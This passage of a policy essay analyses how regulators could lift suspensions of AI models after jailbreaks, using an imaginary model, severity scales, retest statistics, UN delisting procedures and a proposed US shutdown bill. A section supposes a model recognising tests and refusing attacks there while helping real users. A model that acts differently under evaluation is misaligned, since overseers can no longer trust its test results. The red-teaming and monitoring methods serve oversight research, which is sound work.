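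Requiring written reasons for each refusal makes both commitments more useful. If the regulator must name what is still missing, each refusal narrows the range the developer has to guess within, which lowers *σ* in the model above. The regulator can also set a deadline for the outcome itself, such as a promise to publish a criterion within 20 working days of the suspension and revisit it after six months. Developers would need some protection against the ratchet effect. The regulator could promise to judge each application by the criterion in force when the developer applied, unless new evidence shows a serious danger that the criterion missed.

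### Three drafts for one model

Suppose a regulator suspends Heron 2, an imaginary model, because users have found a jailbreak and obtained working attacks on the control systems of water plants. A vague exit condition might read:

> The suspension will end when the agency is satisfied that the developer has adequately reduced the risk to water plants.

The developer could make the cheapest visible change, submit a long safety report, have its customers complain to ministers every week about the delay, and offer the agency free use of its next model. If officials gave in, nobody could prove that they were wrong to call the reduction adequate. A developer that fixed the problem better but had less political support might wait longer.

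A rigid condition removes the room for lobbying:

> The suspension will end automatically when Heron 2 blocks at least 396 of the 400 prompts in Annex A.

The developer can train a classifier on those 400 prompts and ignore every rewording of them. It could also block any request that mentions water, pass the test, and remove the filter the next day, because the condition doesn't cover what happens after the model returns. The model can let four prompts through, even if they are the four most dangerous. If researchers discover a worse jailbreak the night before the test, the agency still has to readmit the model and then issue a new order.

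A mixed condition fixes the procedure and the deadlines, tests the outcome on unseen attacks, and leaves the agency a limited power to refuse:

> Within ten working days, the agency will publish the kinds of attack on water plants that Heron 2 must resist. When the developer applies, an outside laboratory will write 400 new attacks of those kinds and try them on the version meant for release, along with 400 ordinary requests from water engineers. Heron 2 passes if it blocks at least 396 attacks and answers at least 380 ordinary requests. The agency will decide within 15 working days of the test. If Heron 2 passes, the agency may refuse it only after finding another way to obtain the same help, which the agency must describe to the developer in writing. The developer must keep the tested safeguards in place after the model returns.

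This is much harder to cheat, but a determined developer would start by applying often. Suppose the true success rate of attacks on Heron 2 is 2 percent, twice what the condition seems to allow. The model would still pass about one test in ten by luck. A developer that changed nothing and applied ten times would have a 64 percent chance of passing at least once. The agency could limit each developer to one application a month and count its earlier results against it. The limit would also slow down honest developers, who gain most from being able to try again.

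The developer might also try to influence the laboratory, which would like to be hired again, so the agency should choose the laboratory and pay it from a fee. Such arrangements don't help with a danger that the condition doesn't mention. If Heron 2 turns out to be just as good at attacking power grids, the developer can correctly argue that this is not "the same help" under the condition's wording. The agency could write "critical infrastructure" instead of "water plants", but then the developer would have to guess how many kinds of infrastructure the laboratory will test.

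## What should a developer have to show before a model or capability returns?

If Heron 2 blocked 396 of 400 new attacks on water plants, the agency would know how the repaired model did on one test, but not why the original jailbreak worked, how much it helped attackers, or how hard it would be to find another. The developer should have to supply evidence on all three. How much evidence is reasonable depends on how dangerous the fault was.

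### How serious was the fault?

On the day the June suspension ended, Anthropic wrote that the industry had no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, so governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic was drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. On 3 July, SecurityBrief UK reported on a fuller draft, named the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

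The scale combines four criteria. To apply them to Heron 2, suppose a researcher spent two months finding the jailbreak and told only the developer. A skilled user needs about 40 attempts to get a working attack.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Heron 2 jailbreak | Rough score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Working attacks that public tools can't produce | High |
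| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or tasks | Several makes of controller, but only in water plants | Medium |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill | About 40 attempts by a skilled user | Low |
| Discoverability | Attackers can easily obtain the technique | Two months of specialist work, kept confidential | Zero |

Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which for Heron 2 would probably fall in the middle of the scale. Under Anthropic's draft rules, they may raise that level but never lower it. They might raise it because no fix is available soon, or because one output is dangerous enough by itself, as an attack on a city's water supply could be. If somebody posted the technique online, its discoverability score would rise from zero to the maximum, even though the model hadn't changed. A capability gain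 of zero ends the scoring at CJS-0, regardless of the other criteria.

An agency could require, as an exit condition, that no known jailbreak of the repaired model rate above CJS-1 on the scale. But an official could keep any model suspended by using the power to raise a level, so the agency would have to give written reasons whenever it used that power.

No regulator has to use the scale, and Anthropic called it an early draft. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) compares Anthropic's idea with CVSS, the severity score security teams use for software flaws, and with two newer systems. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw,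 and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. A regulator would need something like SSVC as well, since a severity level doesn't settle whether to suspend a model.

An obvious objection is that developers wrote the scale. By Anthropic's test results, the bypass that led to the June suspension would score close to zero for capability gain, because every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was therefore proposing a scale that would give a very low rating to the reason for its own suspension.

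In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and gain from understating them. They still support the CJS scale, but they want independent experts to hear appeals and want companies to publish how often they overrule those experts. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has some stake in more outside review. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would instead have government agencies write the hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities.

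The four criteria seem sensible, and an agency starting from nothing would probably choose similar ones. The conflict of interest matters more when scoring a finding, especially for capability gain, where the scorer chooses what to compare the model with.

### Can other models already do it?

If an exit condition compares a suspended model with what attackers can already use, the result will change over time. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before that date, a model that could be jailbroken into finding the flaw would have helped attackers greatly. Today the same behaviour would not help them, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

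The result depends heavily on which models count as the baseline, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls that an open question. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the fairest comparison because their makers can't recall them and attackers will keep whatever help they give. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses this kind of baseline. It lets a hypothetical developer skip certain protections against theft for a model weaker than an open-weight model that is already available.

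A rival's closed model is a worse comparison. The regulator could restrict the rival too, and the rival's safeguards may keep attackers away from the capability. Those safeguards vary widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions in July. Two withstood the attacks, but the testers jailbroke each of the others for under $300. If the baseline included everything the two jailbroken models would do, the worst-protected models on the market would set the standard for the rest.

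The comparison should also include how reliably each model succeeds and how much time and skill an attacker needs. Suppose Heron 2 writes a working attack in one run out of two, and an open-weight model in one out of 500. Both models can write it, but an attacker using Heron 2 needs far less time and may not need the skill to recognise which of 500 outputs works.

The condition also creates an incentive problem. The baseline rises whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model, so a developer could meet the condition by waiting. In the earlier model of the repair decision, this raises *q*, the chance that the restriction ends without a repair. That is acceptable if the restriction exists only to remove a hazard, because keeping one model off the market no longer reduces that hazard.

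A regulator should therefore lift a suspension if open-weight models offer attackers the same help as the suspended model, even if the developer has not fixed anything. If only competitors' closed models do, that is a stronger reason to investigate those models than to lift the suspension.

### The cause and the repair

When the comparison doesn't settle the matter, the developer has to explain first why its safeguards failed, then show that it has fixed the fault. Fable 5, for example, has several layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, uses classifiers to block requests and outputs, and analyses usage afterwards for signs of misuse.

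Heron 2's developer should use its logs to show what each layer did with the original prompts. If the classifier rated them as suspicious but just below its blocking threshold, the developer can lower the threshold. If the classifier rated them as harmless, it needs new training examples. If the prompts never reached the classifier, retraining it wouldn't help.

When engineers can't explain why a neural network misjudged a request, they should at least show that the repair works against a whole family of similar attacks, not only the reported wording. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block an entire class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 supports their view for one technique.

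### Retesting the reported fault

Suppose an outside laboratory tries the reported jailbreak on the repaired model 300 times and it never works. If the jailbreak's true success rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. The laboratory can therefore be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, when no attempt succeeds, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is three divided by the number of trials, so lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials.

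A few failures widen the range. Three failures in 300 trials give an observed rate of 1 percent, but the true rate could be as high as 2.6 percent at the same level of confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. The laboratory might have written 30 versions of the jailbreak and run each one ten times. If each version either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the laboratory has only 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then 9.5 percent of versions, almost ten times higher.

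Someone also has to judge whether each jailbreak attempt succeeded. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JADES*, argue that existing scoring methods often misread a model's responses and disagree with human judges. If 300 trials show no successful jailbreak, the upper limit on the true success rate is 1 percent. That limit rises to 1.25 percent if the scoring method misses one success in five, and to 10 percent if it misses nine in ten. The laboratory should check its scoring against the judgments of experts who can tell whether an attack on a water plant would work.

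Even a low failure rate may not keep attackers out, because they can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in one attempt at 1.4 percent in its chemical misuse test. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. To prevent that, the developer would need to catch the attacker during the earlier failed attempts, and a retest of single prompts can't measure whether it would.

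### Searching for related faults

Attackers also learn from each refusal, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first. In a week-long public challenge on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, 339 researchers logged more than 300,000 chat interactions and four teams earned bounties for serious jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. That is one successful team for more than 75,000 interactions, a rate that could look very good in a laboratory report even though attackers had found serious jailbreaks.

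Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve. Davies also found that a model's general capability explains less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks, so Heron 2's developer can't argue that a more capable version will be safer.

A better search for weaknesses gives skilled outsiders time, money and permission to change tactics, and its results include what it cost them to break the safeguards. FAR.AI's leaderboard measures safeguards this way. The result still depends on who searches. Five days after FAR.AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards had held, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide variety of harmful requests, that had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's testers may have missed it, or OpenAI may have fixed it before they began testing.

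An agency can estimate how many jailbreaks a search has missed by hiring two teams that don't talk to each other. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Suppose the first team finds ten jailbreaks and the second finds eight, and four of them are the same. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so it probably finds about 40 percent of all the jailbreaks, which would put the total at about 20. The teams have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the same easy ones.

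The tests should also be new to the developer. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, and it collects attacks through public competitions, which brings in ideas that a developer's staff might not have. But a private test can lose its value after one use if the laboratory sends its prompts through the developer's servers, because the developer can record them and train on them before the next application. The laboratory should either run the model on its own machines or write new prompts each time.

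### When a model recognises the test

A model may recognise a question as part of a test even if it has never seen the question before, perhaps because the scenario is too neat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release may miss dangerous capabilities. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found evidence that models' awareness of being evaluated reduces covert misbehaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule.

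Heron 2, a suspended model, might refuse 400 obvious test attacks and then help a real customer who asks for much the same thing. This risk is most serious when the developer relies on the model's own refusals. A separate classifier that only labels requests is less able to behave strategically, though it too may have learned what test prompts usually look like.

Keeping the questions private doesn't solve this problem. The laboratory can make its tests more realistic by hiding attacks in long working sessions, with files and tools, modeled on real use. It can also ask an independent group to guess which sessions are tests. If people or another model can easily pick them out, Heron 2 probably can too, and the agency should give less weight to a good score.

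### The cost to legitimate users

Even a low error rate can inconvenience many people when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and Heron 2's new classifier blocks 99 percent of attacks and 2 percent of harmless requests. In a million requests, it would stop 99 of the 100 attacks and would wrongly block about 20,000 harmless requests, or roughly 200 for every attack stopped.

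These errors also reduce safety, because an engineer repairing a water company's software looks much like someone attacking it and may be blocked. Sending blocked requests to an older model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, means the errors do less harm but doesn't prevent them.

The developer should report how often harmful requests get through and how often harmless ones are blocked, using the same version and settings for both. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. But water engineers may send only one request in 1,000, so a classifier could block half of theirs while hardly affecting a general index. The agency should ask how often harmless requests are blocked among the people whose work most resembles the attack.

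### Monitoring after the return

Finally, the developer has to show that it will notice if the repair fails. Random checks work poorly when attacks are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains an attack, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one. The developer has to select suspicious conversations for review, and it should select them with something other than the classifier it is checking, because that classifier would miss the same attacks again.

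Outsiders will find some failures first, so the developer also needs a working way to receive reports. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Anthropic has a better programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5, which anyone can use without signing a confidentiality agreement, although it doesn't pay. Before Heron 2 returns, the agency could send its developer a realistic report under another name and time how long an engineer takes to respond.

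*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early account of how to restore service after a dangerous fault. It adapted incident response, the routine that security teams follow after a breach, for developers that restrict their own released models. The process has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Because the plan includes recovery, a developer can decide before any incident which logs to keep and who will check the repair. O'Brien and colleagues also recognised that companies have reasons to avoid restricting a model, including the damage to their business. Those reasons still apply during recovery, so a regulator can borrow the process but shouldn't leave the developer to judge its own recovery.

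### Putting the evidence into a safety case

All this can leave an agency with hundreds of pages and no clear argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how to build one for the risk of cyberattacks. The developer starts with a main claim and divides it into narrower ones. The developer then describes how an attack could cause harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for the steps of that attack, and connects the results to the main claim.

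The template is for showing that a model *lacks* dangerous capabilities. Heron 2 has one, so its developer would need to argue that the safeguards keep attackers from using it. The main claim might rest on five others:

- The developer has found the cause of the jailbreak.
- The repair stops the reported technique and close variants.
- A skilled search found no other jailbreak of similar severity.
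- The model behaves in real use as it does in tests.
- The developer will detect and fix a new jailbreak before it causes serious harm.

Setting out the claims makes it easier to see which are weak, and for many models that will be the fourth. It also guards against mistaking many fairly good pieces of evidence for certainty. If all five claims must hold, and each is independently 95 percent likely, the chance that they all hold is only 77 percent.

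A developer may write a safety case to justify a conclusion it has already chosen. Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits, so an AI developer's safety case may also have a weak basis. The agency should pay a second team to write the best case against release and make the developer answer it.

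### Restoring a single capability

If an agency has restricted only Heron 2's ability to find software vulnerabilities, the developer has to show that it can separate acceptable uses of that ability from dangerous ones, but doesn't have to defend the whole model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists ways to restrict a model without shutting it down, including limits on particular users, how often they have access, and what they may use it for. A developer can restore a capability by relaxing the same limits.

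Anthropic's draft divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, which would suit lifting restrictions one type of task at a time. The last two columns below show one way an agency might use the categories.

| Category | Examples | Who could regain access | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Everyone | Few wrongly blocked requests |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Everyone | Comparison with open-weight models |
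| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Approved users | Checks on identity and permission |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power | Nobody | Attacks by outside testers fail |

The agency should set a separate ceiling on wrongly blocked requests for each category it reopens. It might allow the developer to block up to 1 percent of benign requests and up to 10 percent of low-risk ones. Without a ceiling, the developer could announce that the capability was back while the classifier still blocked most people who tried to use the capability.

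A ceiling can also be impossible to meet. A 10 percent limit on blocked low-risk requests would force Anthropic to narrow Fable 5's safety margin, which would let more dangerous requests through. Before setting the limits, the agency should ask the developer to show how many attacks get past the classifier at several settings. If no setting satisfies both limits, the developer must either improve the classifier or give users access to the capability individually.

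Restoring a capability only to selected users works when the text of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate. A contractor testing a water company's login page may type exactly what an attacker would, but only the contractor has permission. Anthropic says it expects to block such work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It already makes similar exceptions in its safeguards against help with weapons, letting some users access models without the usual classifier limits.

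The developer then needs different evidence, because the main danger is that the wrong person gets an approved account. Suppose 100 organisations each have 50 approved users, and attackers take over one account in 1,000 each year. The developer should expect attackers to gain access to the restored capability through about five accounts a year. It would have to show how quickly it can detect a stolen account and how much damage an attacker could do before losing access.

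## Who should decide, and by when?

Howard Lutnick suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and he also decided when to lift the suspension. An authority that decides when to end its own restrictions has advantages. It knows the case, may hold intelligence nobody else can see, can act within hours, and will have to answer for any attack that follows. But lifting a restriction soon after imposing it can look like an admission that it was never needed. If the official who signed the order would rather wait, nobody is in a position to contradict him.

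The United Nations has an independent reviewer examine each petition for removal from one of its sanctions lists. For its other lists, removal has depended almost entirely on what governments wanted.

### Two routes off a UN list

People and organisations on the UN's list for ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida face an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. They can petition for removal through the Ombudsperson, an office the Security Council created in 2009. The Ombudsperson asks governments for their evidence, usually interviews the petitioner in person, and sends a report with a recommendation to a committee of the Security Council's 15 members. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the petitioner is removed after 60 days unless all 15 members vote to reject the recommendation or one of them refers the case to the Security Council itself. *UN Individual Sanctions Listing and Delisting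 Patterns* (Niederberger and Biersteker, 2022) found that no vote had ever overturned a recommendation.

The Ombudsperson asks whether there is a good enough reason to keep the person on the list today, and does not review the original decision, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). A petitioner who did finance Al-Qaida in 2005 can therefore succeed by showing that he has since broken with it.

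By March 2025, the committee had decided 105 petitions through this process, granting 72 and refusing 33, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). That is a success rate of 69 percent, but people with strong cases are presumably more likely to apply. Many listed people may not know they can petition, and the Ombudsperson has blamed poor awareness for the low number of petitions.

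The process is slow. The five cases the committee decided between July 2024 and March 2025 each took 12 to 14 months. Governments had six months of that to provide information, though they had only four for a petition accepted in March 2025. The committee refused three of the five petitions on the day the Ombudsperson presented his report, while the two successful petitioners waited about two months longer.

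People on the UN's other lists have to use the Focal Point for De-listing. Until 2024 this was an office in the UN Secretariat that forwarded each petition, without a recommendation, to the governments that had proposed the listing and to the petitioner's own government. If one of them recommended delisting, the committee voted, and a single objection kept the petitioner on the list. If none replied within three months, the petition went to the whole committee and failed unless a member recommended delisting within another month.

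The UN Focal Point for De-listing received 122 petitions between 2007 and 2023, according to its *2023 informal report of the Focal Point for De-listing*. One from 2014 was still open at the end of 2023 because governments kept asking for more time. Results varied greatly between lists. Eleven people came off the Liberia list through this process and seven stayed on, while one came off the Democratic Republic of the Congo list and eight stayed on (United Nations, 2024). Before the 2024 reform, the sanctions lawyer Maya Lester told Canadian legislators that the Focal Point was "not an effective way of dealing with delisting requests" (transcript on openparliament.ca). She thought the Ombudsperson provided real due process.

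The voting rules alone would produce very different results. Suppose each of the 15 members independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a deserving petition. The petition would succeed only 46 percent of the time if all 15 had to accept it, but almost always if all 15 had to reject it to block delisting. Niederberger and Biersteker report that delistings rose after the Ombudsperson's office opened but not after the Focal Point's did. The Ombudsperson's office doesn't account for the whole increase, because the Security Council was also under pressure to clean up its Al-Qaida list and was using delistings to encourage talks with the Taliban.

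In July 2024 the Security Council made the Focal Point more like the Ombudsperson. The Secretary-General now appoints someone from outside the Secretariat, who gathers evidence, talks to the petitioner and writes an independent report. But a petition still fails if no government recommends that it go forward. Switzerland regretted that the committee would not have to decide every request by default, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024).

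Even a successful petition to the Ombudsperson may not free someone from national sanctions. Of 251 people and organisations removed from the UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida list by late 2021, 94 remained under the United States' own sanctions. An independent reviewer of AI restrictions would have the same problem if it could lift one department's order on a model but not another's.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

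On 23 July 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a new power to shut down AI systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June, and that the government needs clear authority and a clear process.

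The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to suspend or shut down a system after a "covered incident". These incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and a company that disobeyed it could be fined up to $20 million a day.

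If the Secretary issues an order at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the system stays off in the meantime. If the developer petitions at the last minute, the Secretary has until the following Monday to decide. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the petition fails. The developer also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

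A decision within a week would be very fast, and because silence counts as refusal, the developer would at least know the outcome. But 48 hours is only long enough to argue that the order was a mistake. Anthropic needed up to 18 days to train its new classifier and get Fable 5 cleared. Under the bill, a developer that finished a repair on the eighteenth day would have no right to a decision on it, and one that finished on the seventieth would also be too late to go to court.

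The bill has no criterion for ending an order, no expiry date and no scheduled review. The Secretary would have to check that the developer had obeyed the order and report to Congress on why it was necessary, but would not have to consider whether it still was. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", but the analogy holds only if restrictions can be lifted.

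The bill also might not have applied to the case that helped inspire it. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with clever prompts, and nobody has reported that the model resisted shutdown or pursued a goal of its own. The bill's definition of a covered incident also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Lieu's office wrote that the bill addresses the problems behind the June suspension, but under this wording Commerce might have had to use the export law again.

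Congress could fix most of the exit problem by letting a developer petition again whenever it has new evidence of a repair, and by giving it another 60 days to go to court after each refusal. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could conveniently make these two small changes then.

### When the official doesn't answer

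Deadlines matter only if something happens when an official misses one. Suppose an agency suspends Heron 2, the imaginary model with the water-plant jailbreak. The developer applies to have it reinstated on day 30, and an outside laboratory reports on day 45 that the model has passed. The agency's decision is due by day 66, but the official in charge never makes one. Under the expiry rule in the table, the original order lasts 90 days.

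| Rule | What happens to Heron 2 | The error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite | It stays off until somebody acts | A safe model stays off, and the developer has no decision to challenge |
| Expires unless renewed | It returns on day 90 | A dangerous model returns because officials ran out of time |
| Refused on silence | The application fails on day 66 | A safe model stays off because nobody read the file |
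| Lifted on silence | It returns on day 66 | A dangerous model returns because nobody read the file |

The right default when no one decides by the deadline depends on how much each error would cost and how good the test is. Suppose 90 percent of models that pass the laboratory's test are safe, and keeping a safe model off the market costs its developer and customers $50 million before somebody corrects the mistake. Keeping the restriction by default then has an expected cost of $45 million. Lifting it by default has an expected cost of a tenth of the harm a dangerous model would do, so lifting is the better default only if that harm is below $450 million.

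An attack on a city's water supply could easily do more damage than the break-even harm, so Heron 2 should probably stay off, but a model suspended for producing insulting pictures of politicians should probably return. A test that is right 99 percent of the time would raise the break-even harm to almost $5 billion, so an agency that invests in testing can set a more generous default.

The default also affects how officials behave. A nervous official can avoid responsibility by doing nothing if a missed deadline keeps the model off the market, but has to read the file or refuse in writing if a missed deadline releases it. Some officials will refuse automatically, so the agency should have to give reasons. Even a default that keeps the model off the market can work if the agency publishes how often it answers late, as the FDA does for drug trials.

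Expiry dates have a different weakness, because they end a restriction even if the developer has done nothing. If Heron 2 will return on day 90 anyway, its developer may wait rather than pay for a repair. Officials who expect this will probably renew every order routinely. Expiry is more useful for ending orders that everyone has forgotten, such as one on a model that customers still want to use but whose developer has gone bankrupt.

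For most faults, a regulator could borrow the Ombudsperson's rule and release a model automatically if the deadline passes without a decision, but only if an independent tester has recommended release. For the most dangerous faults, a missed deadline could instead pass the decision to a named superior, who would have five days to sign a refusal or a release. Every order could also expire after six months unless an official signs a new finding that the hazard remains.

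### What must an excluded supplier hear?

A developer can't use any of these procedures well if it doesn't know what the authority wants fixed. US supply-chain law comes close to requiring the government to explain this. Under section 1323 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, an interagency council can recommend excluding a supplier from federal procurement. It must notify the supplier, name the criteria it used, and allow 30 days for a reply. The notice must also describe steps that might lead the council to withdraw its recommendation, but only "where practicable", and the council decides this in its "sole and unreviewable discretion", so no court can make it include them.

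Section 4713 lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's purchases, and Hegseth used it against Anthropic. The supplier gets notice and 30 days to reply, although the agency head can delay both for urgent national security reasons. The section doesn't require the agency to mention any steps the supplier could take. The agency head must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, so someone should have considered alternatives, but the supplier may never learn what they were.

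Neither section gives an excluded company the right to know what would end its exclusion. Congress could change this by requiring every notice to list the steps that would probably be enough, or to state that the agency knows of none. An agency would sometimes have to state that it knows of none, for example when it suspects that a foreign government controls the supplier. But the developer would then at least know not to spend $20 million on a repair that could not help.

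A written list would also show outsiders when an agency is using an exclusion as leverage. If officials cite the risk of sabotage to justify a restriction and then list a change in contract terms as the remedy, a judge can ask what the contract terms have to do with sabotage.

### Evidence the developer cannot see

Governments will sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence. For example, an intelligence agency may know that a hostile state is using a jailbreak only because it has an informant there. The developer still needs enough information to repair the model. This conflicts with the need for secrecy less often than officials may assume, because the developer's engineers need the prompts and the model's outputs but don't need to know who found them or how.

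The Ombudsperson reads secret evidence on the petitioner's behalf. The office has 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information. Since 2024 petitioners have received a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's report, rather than only a summary. Lester said that people on the EU's sanctions lists, by contrast, usually see the evidence only after going to court.

The Ombudsperson can't force a government to share information. In the two cases that ended between April and September 2024, seven governments did not respond. But he bases his recommendation only on the information he has gathered, so a government that withholds evidence makes the petitioner's case easier. A reviewer of AI restrictions could apply the same rule. If an agency claimed to know of a second jailbreak but would not show it even to a reviewer with a security clearance, the reviewer would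 decide as if the jailbreak did not exist.

This is risky because the second jailbreak might be real. The agency could still overrule the reviewer, but a senior official would have to sign the decision and report it to a legislative committee with access to classified information. That seems a reasonable requirement when the agency is relying on evidence that nobody outside it has examined.

### How independent are the testers?

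CAISI, which examined Fable 5's safeguards, belongs to the Commerce Department, which had suspended the model. Even if CAISI's researchers are honest, they may have no say over when their superiors use or publish a result. The public learned of their favourable opinion from Anthropic, which benefited from it. The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, which tries to attract AI companies to Britain. But the institute has no stake in a dispute between the US government and an American developer, so it could provide a useful second opinion if US officials were willing to share the details of a dangerous jailbreak with an ally.

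Formal independence may not be enough, as the Ombudsperson has found. The Security Council forbids the Ombudsperson to take instructions from any government. Yet in the 2025 report Richard Malanjum, who then held the post, said a UN cash shortage had forced him to cancel interviews with a petitioner and a character witness. The committee gave him two more months, and he made the trip when money became available. Slow translation delayed other cases. His contract depended on budget approval. Six months earlier, he had warned that the office still lacked full autonomy and had no deputy to protect its staff when the post was empty.

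The UN's new Focal Point faced similar pressure before it started work. *Proposed programme budget for 2025* (UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, 2024) records a request for $793,100 to run the office for a year, and counts 414 people and 104 organisations on the lists the office covers. The committee recommended hiring a more junior lawyer than the Secretary-General had proposed, and no research assistant.

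An AI tester needs more money than that, because it has to pay for computing and compete with developers for staff. It should have a budget fixed for several years and a director whom the restricting authority cannot dismiss. It should send each result to the developer and the authority on the same day, so that neither can hide a result it dislikes.

A tester's capacity matters as much as its independence. Suppose a tester has one team, each test takes ten working days, and a newly discovered jailbreak leads an agency to suspend four models at once. If all four developers apply together, the last gets its result after eight weeks. If a model's value halves every four months, that last model will have lost about 27 percent of its value by then, even if its developer was the first to finish its repair. The agency could approve several outside laboratories in advance to handle such a rush, although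 it would have to check that they don't depend on the developers for most of their income.

### Courts as a last resort

Judges are more independent than any of these bodies, but they are slow. The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon took five to seven months to rule, long enough for a suspended model to lose more than half its value at the same rate. A court can grant temporary relief much sooner, as Judge Lin did after 17 days, but judges are reluctant to when the government cites an active conflict.

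Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a classifier works. Lester described US courts as much more deferential to the Treasury on sanctions than European courts are to EU authorities. Some deference makes sense, since a judge who wrongly releases a dangerous model can't easily correct the mistake. Judges are better at checking whether an agency gave reasons, disclosed what it could, met its deadlines, and applied its published criterion.

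A court can help a developer that has repaired its model only if it can review a refusal to lift the restriction. The most relevant US laws mainly let companies challenge the original order. A right to challenge each refusal would let the judge look at the model as it is now. It would also give the agency a reason to keep a proper record of every application, because the agency might have to defend its refusal in court a month later.

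## Should access return in stages, and when may it be withdrawn again?

Officials usually have to decide whether to restore access to a repaired model before anyone can be sure that the repair works. A staged return lets them widen access as evidence comes in, and they can reimpose the restriction if later evidence is unfavorable. Both options make approval safer, but they can also leave the developer with much less access than it thought it had earned.

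### What stages buy

Suppose the repair to the imaginary Heron 2 has a fault, and the model still helps with an attack in one working session out of 50,000. If everyone regains access at once and customers run ten million sessions in the first week, the model will help with about 200 attacks. If the first stage allows only 200,000 sessions, it will help with about four, and there is a 98 percent chance of at least one case for engineers to find. A stage of 10,000 sessions would do less harm, but the fault would have about an 80 percent chance of never appearing.

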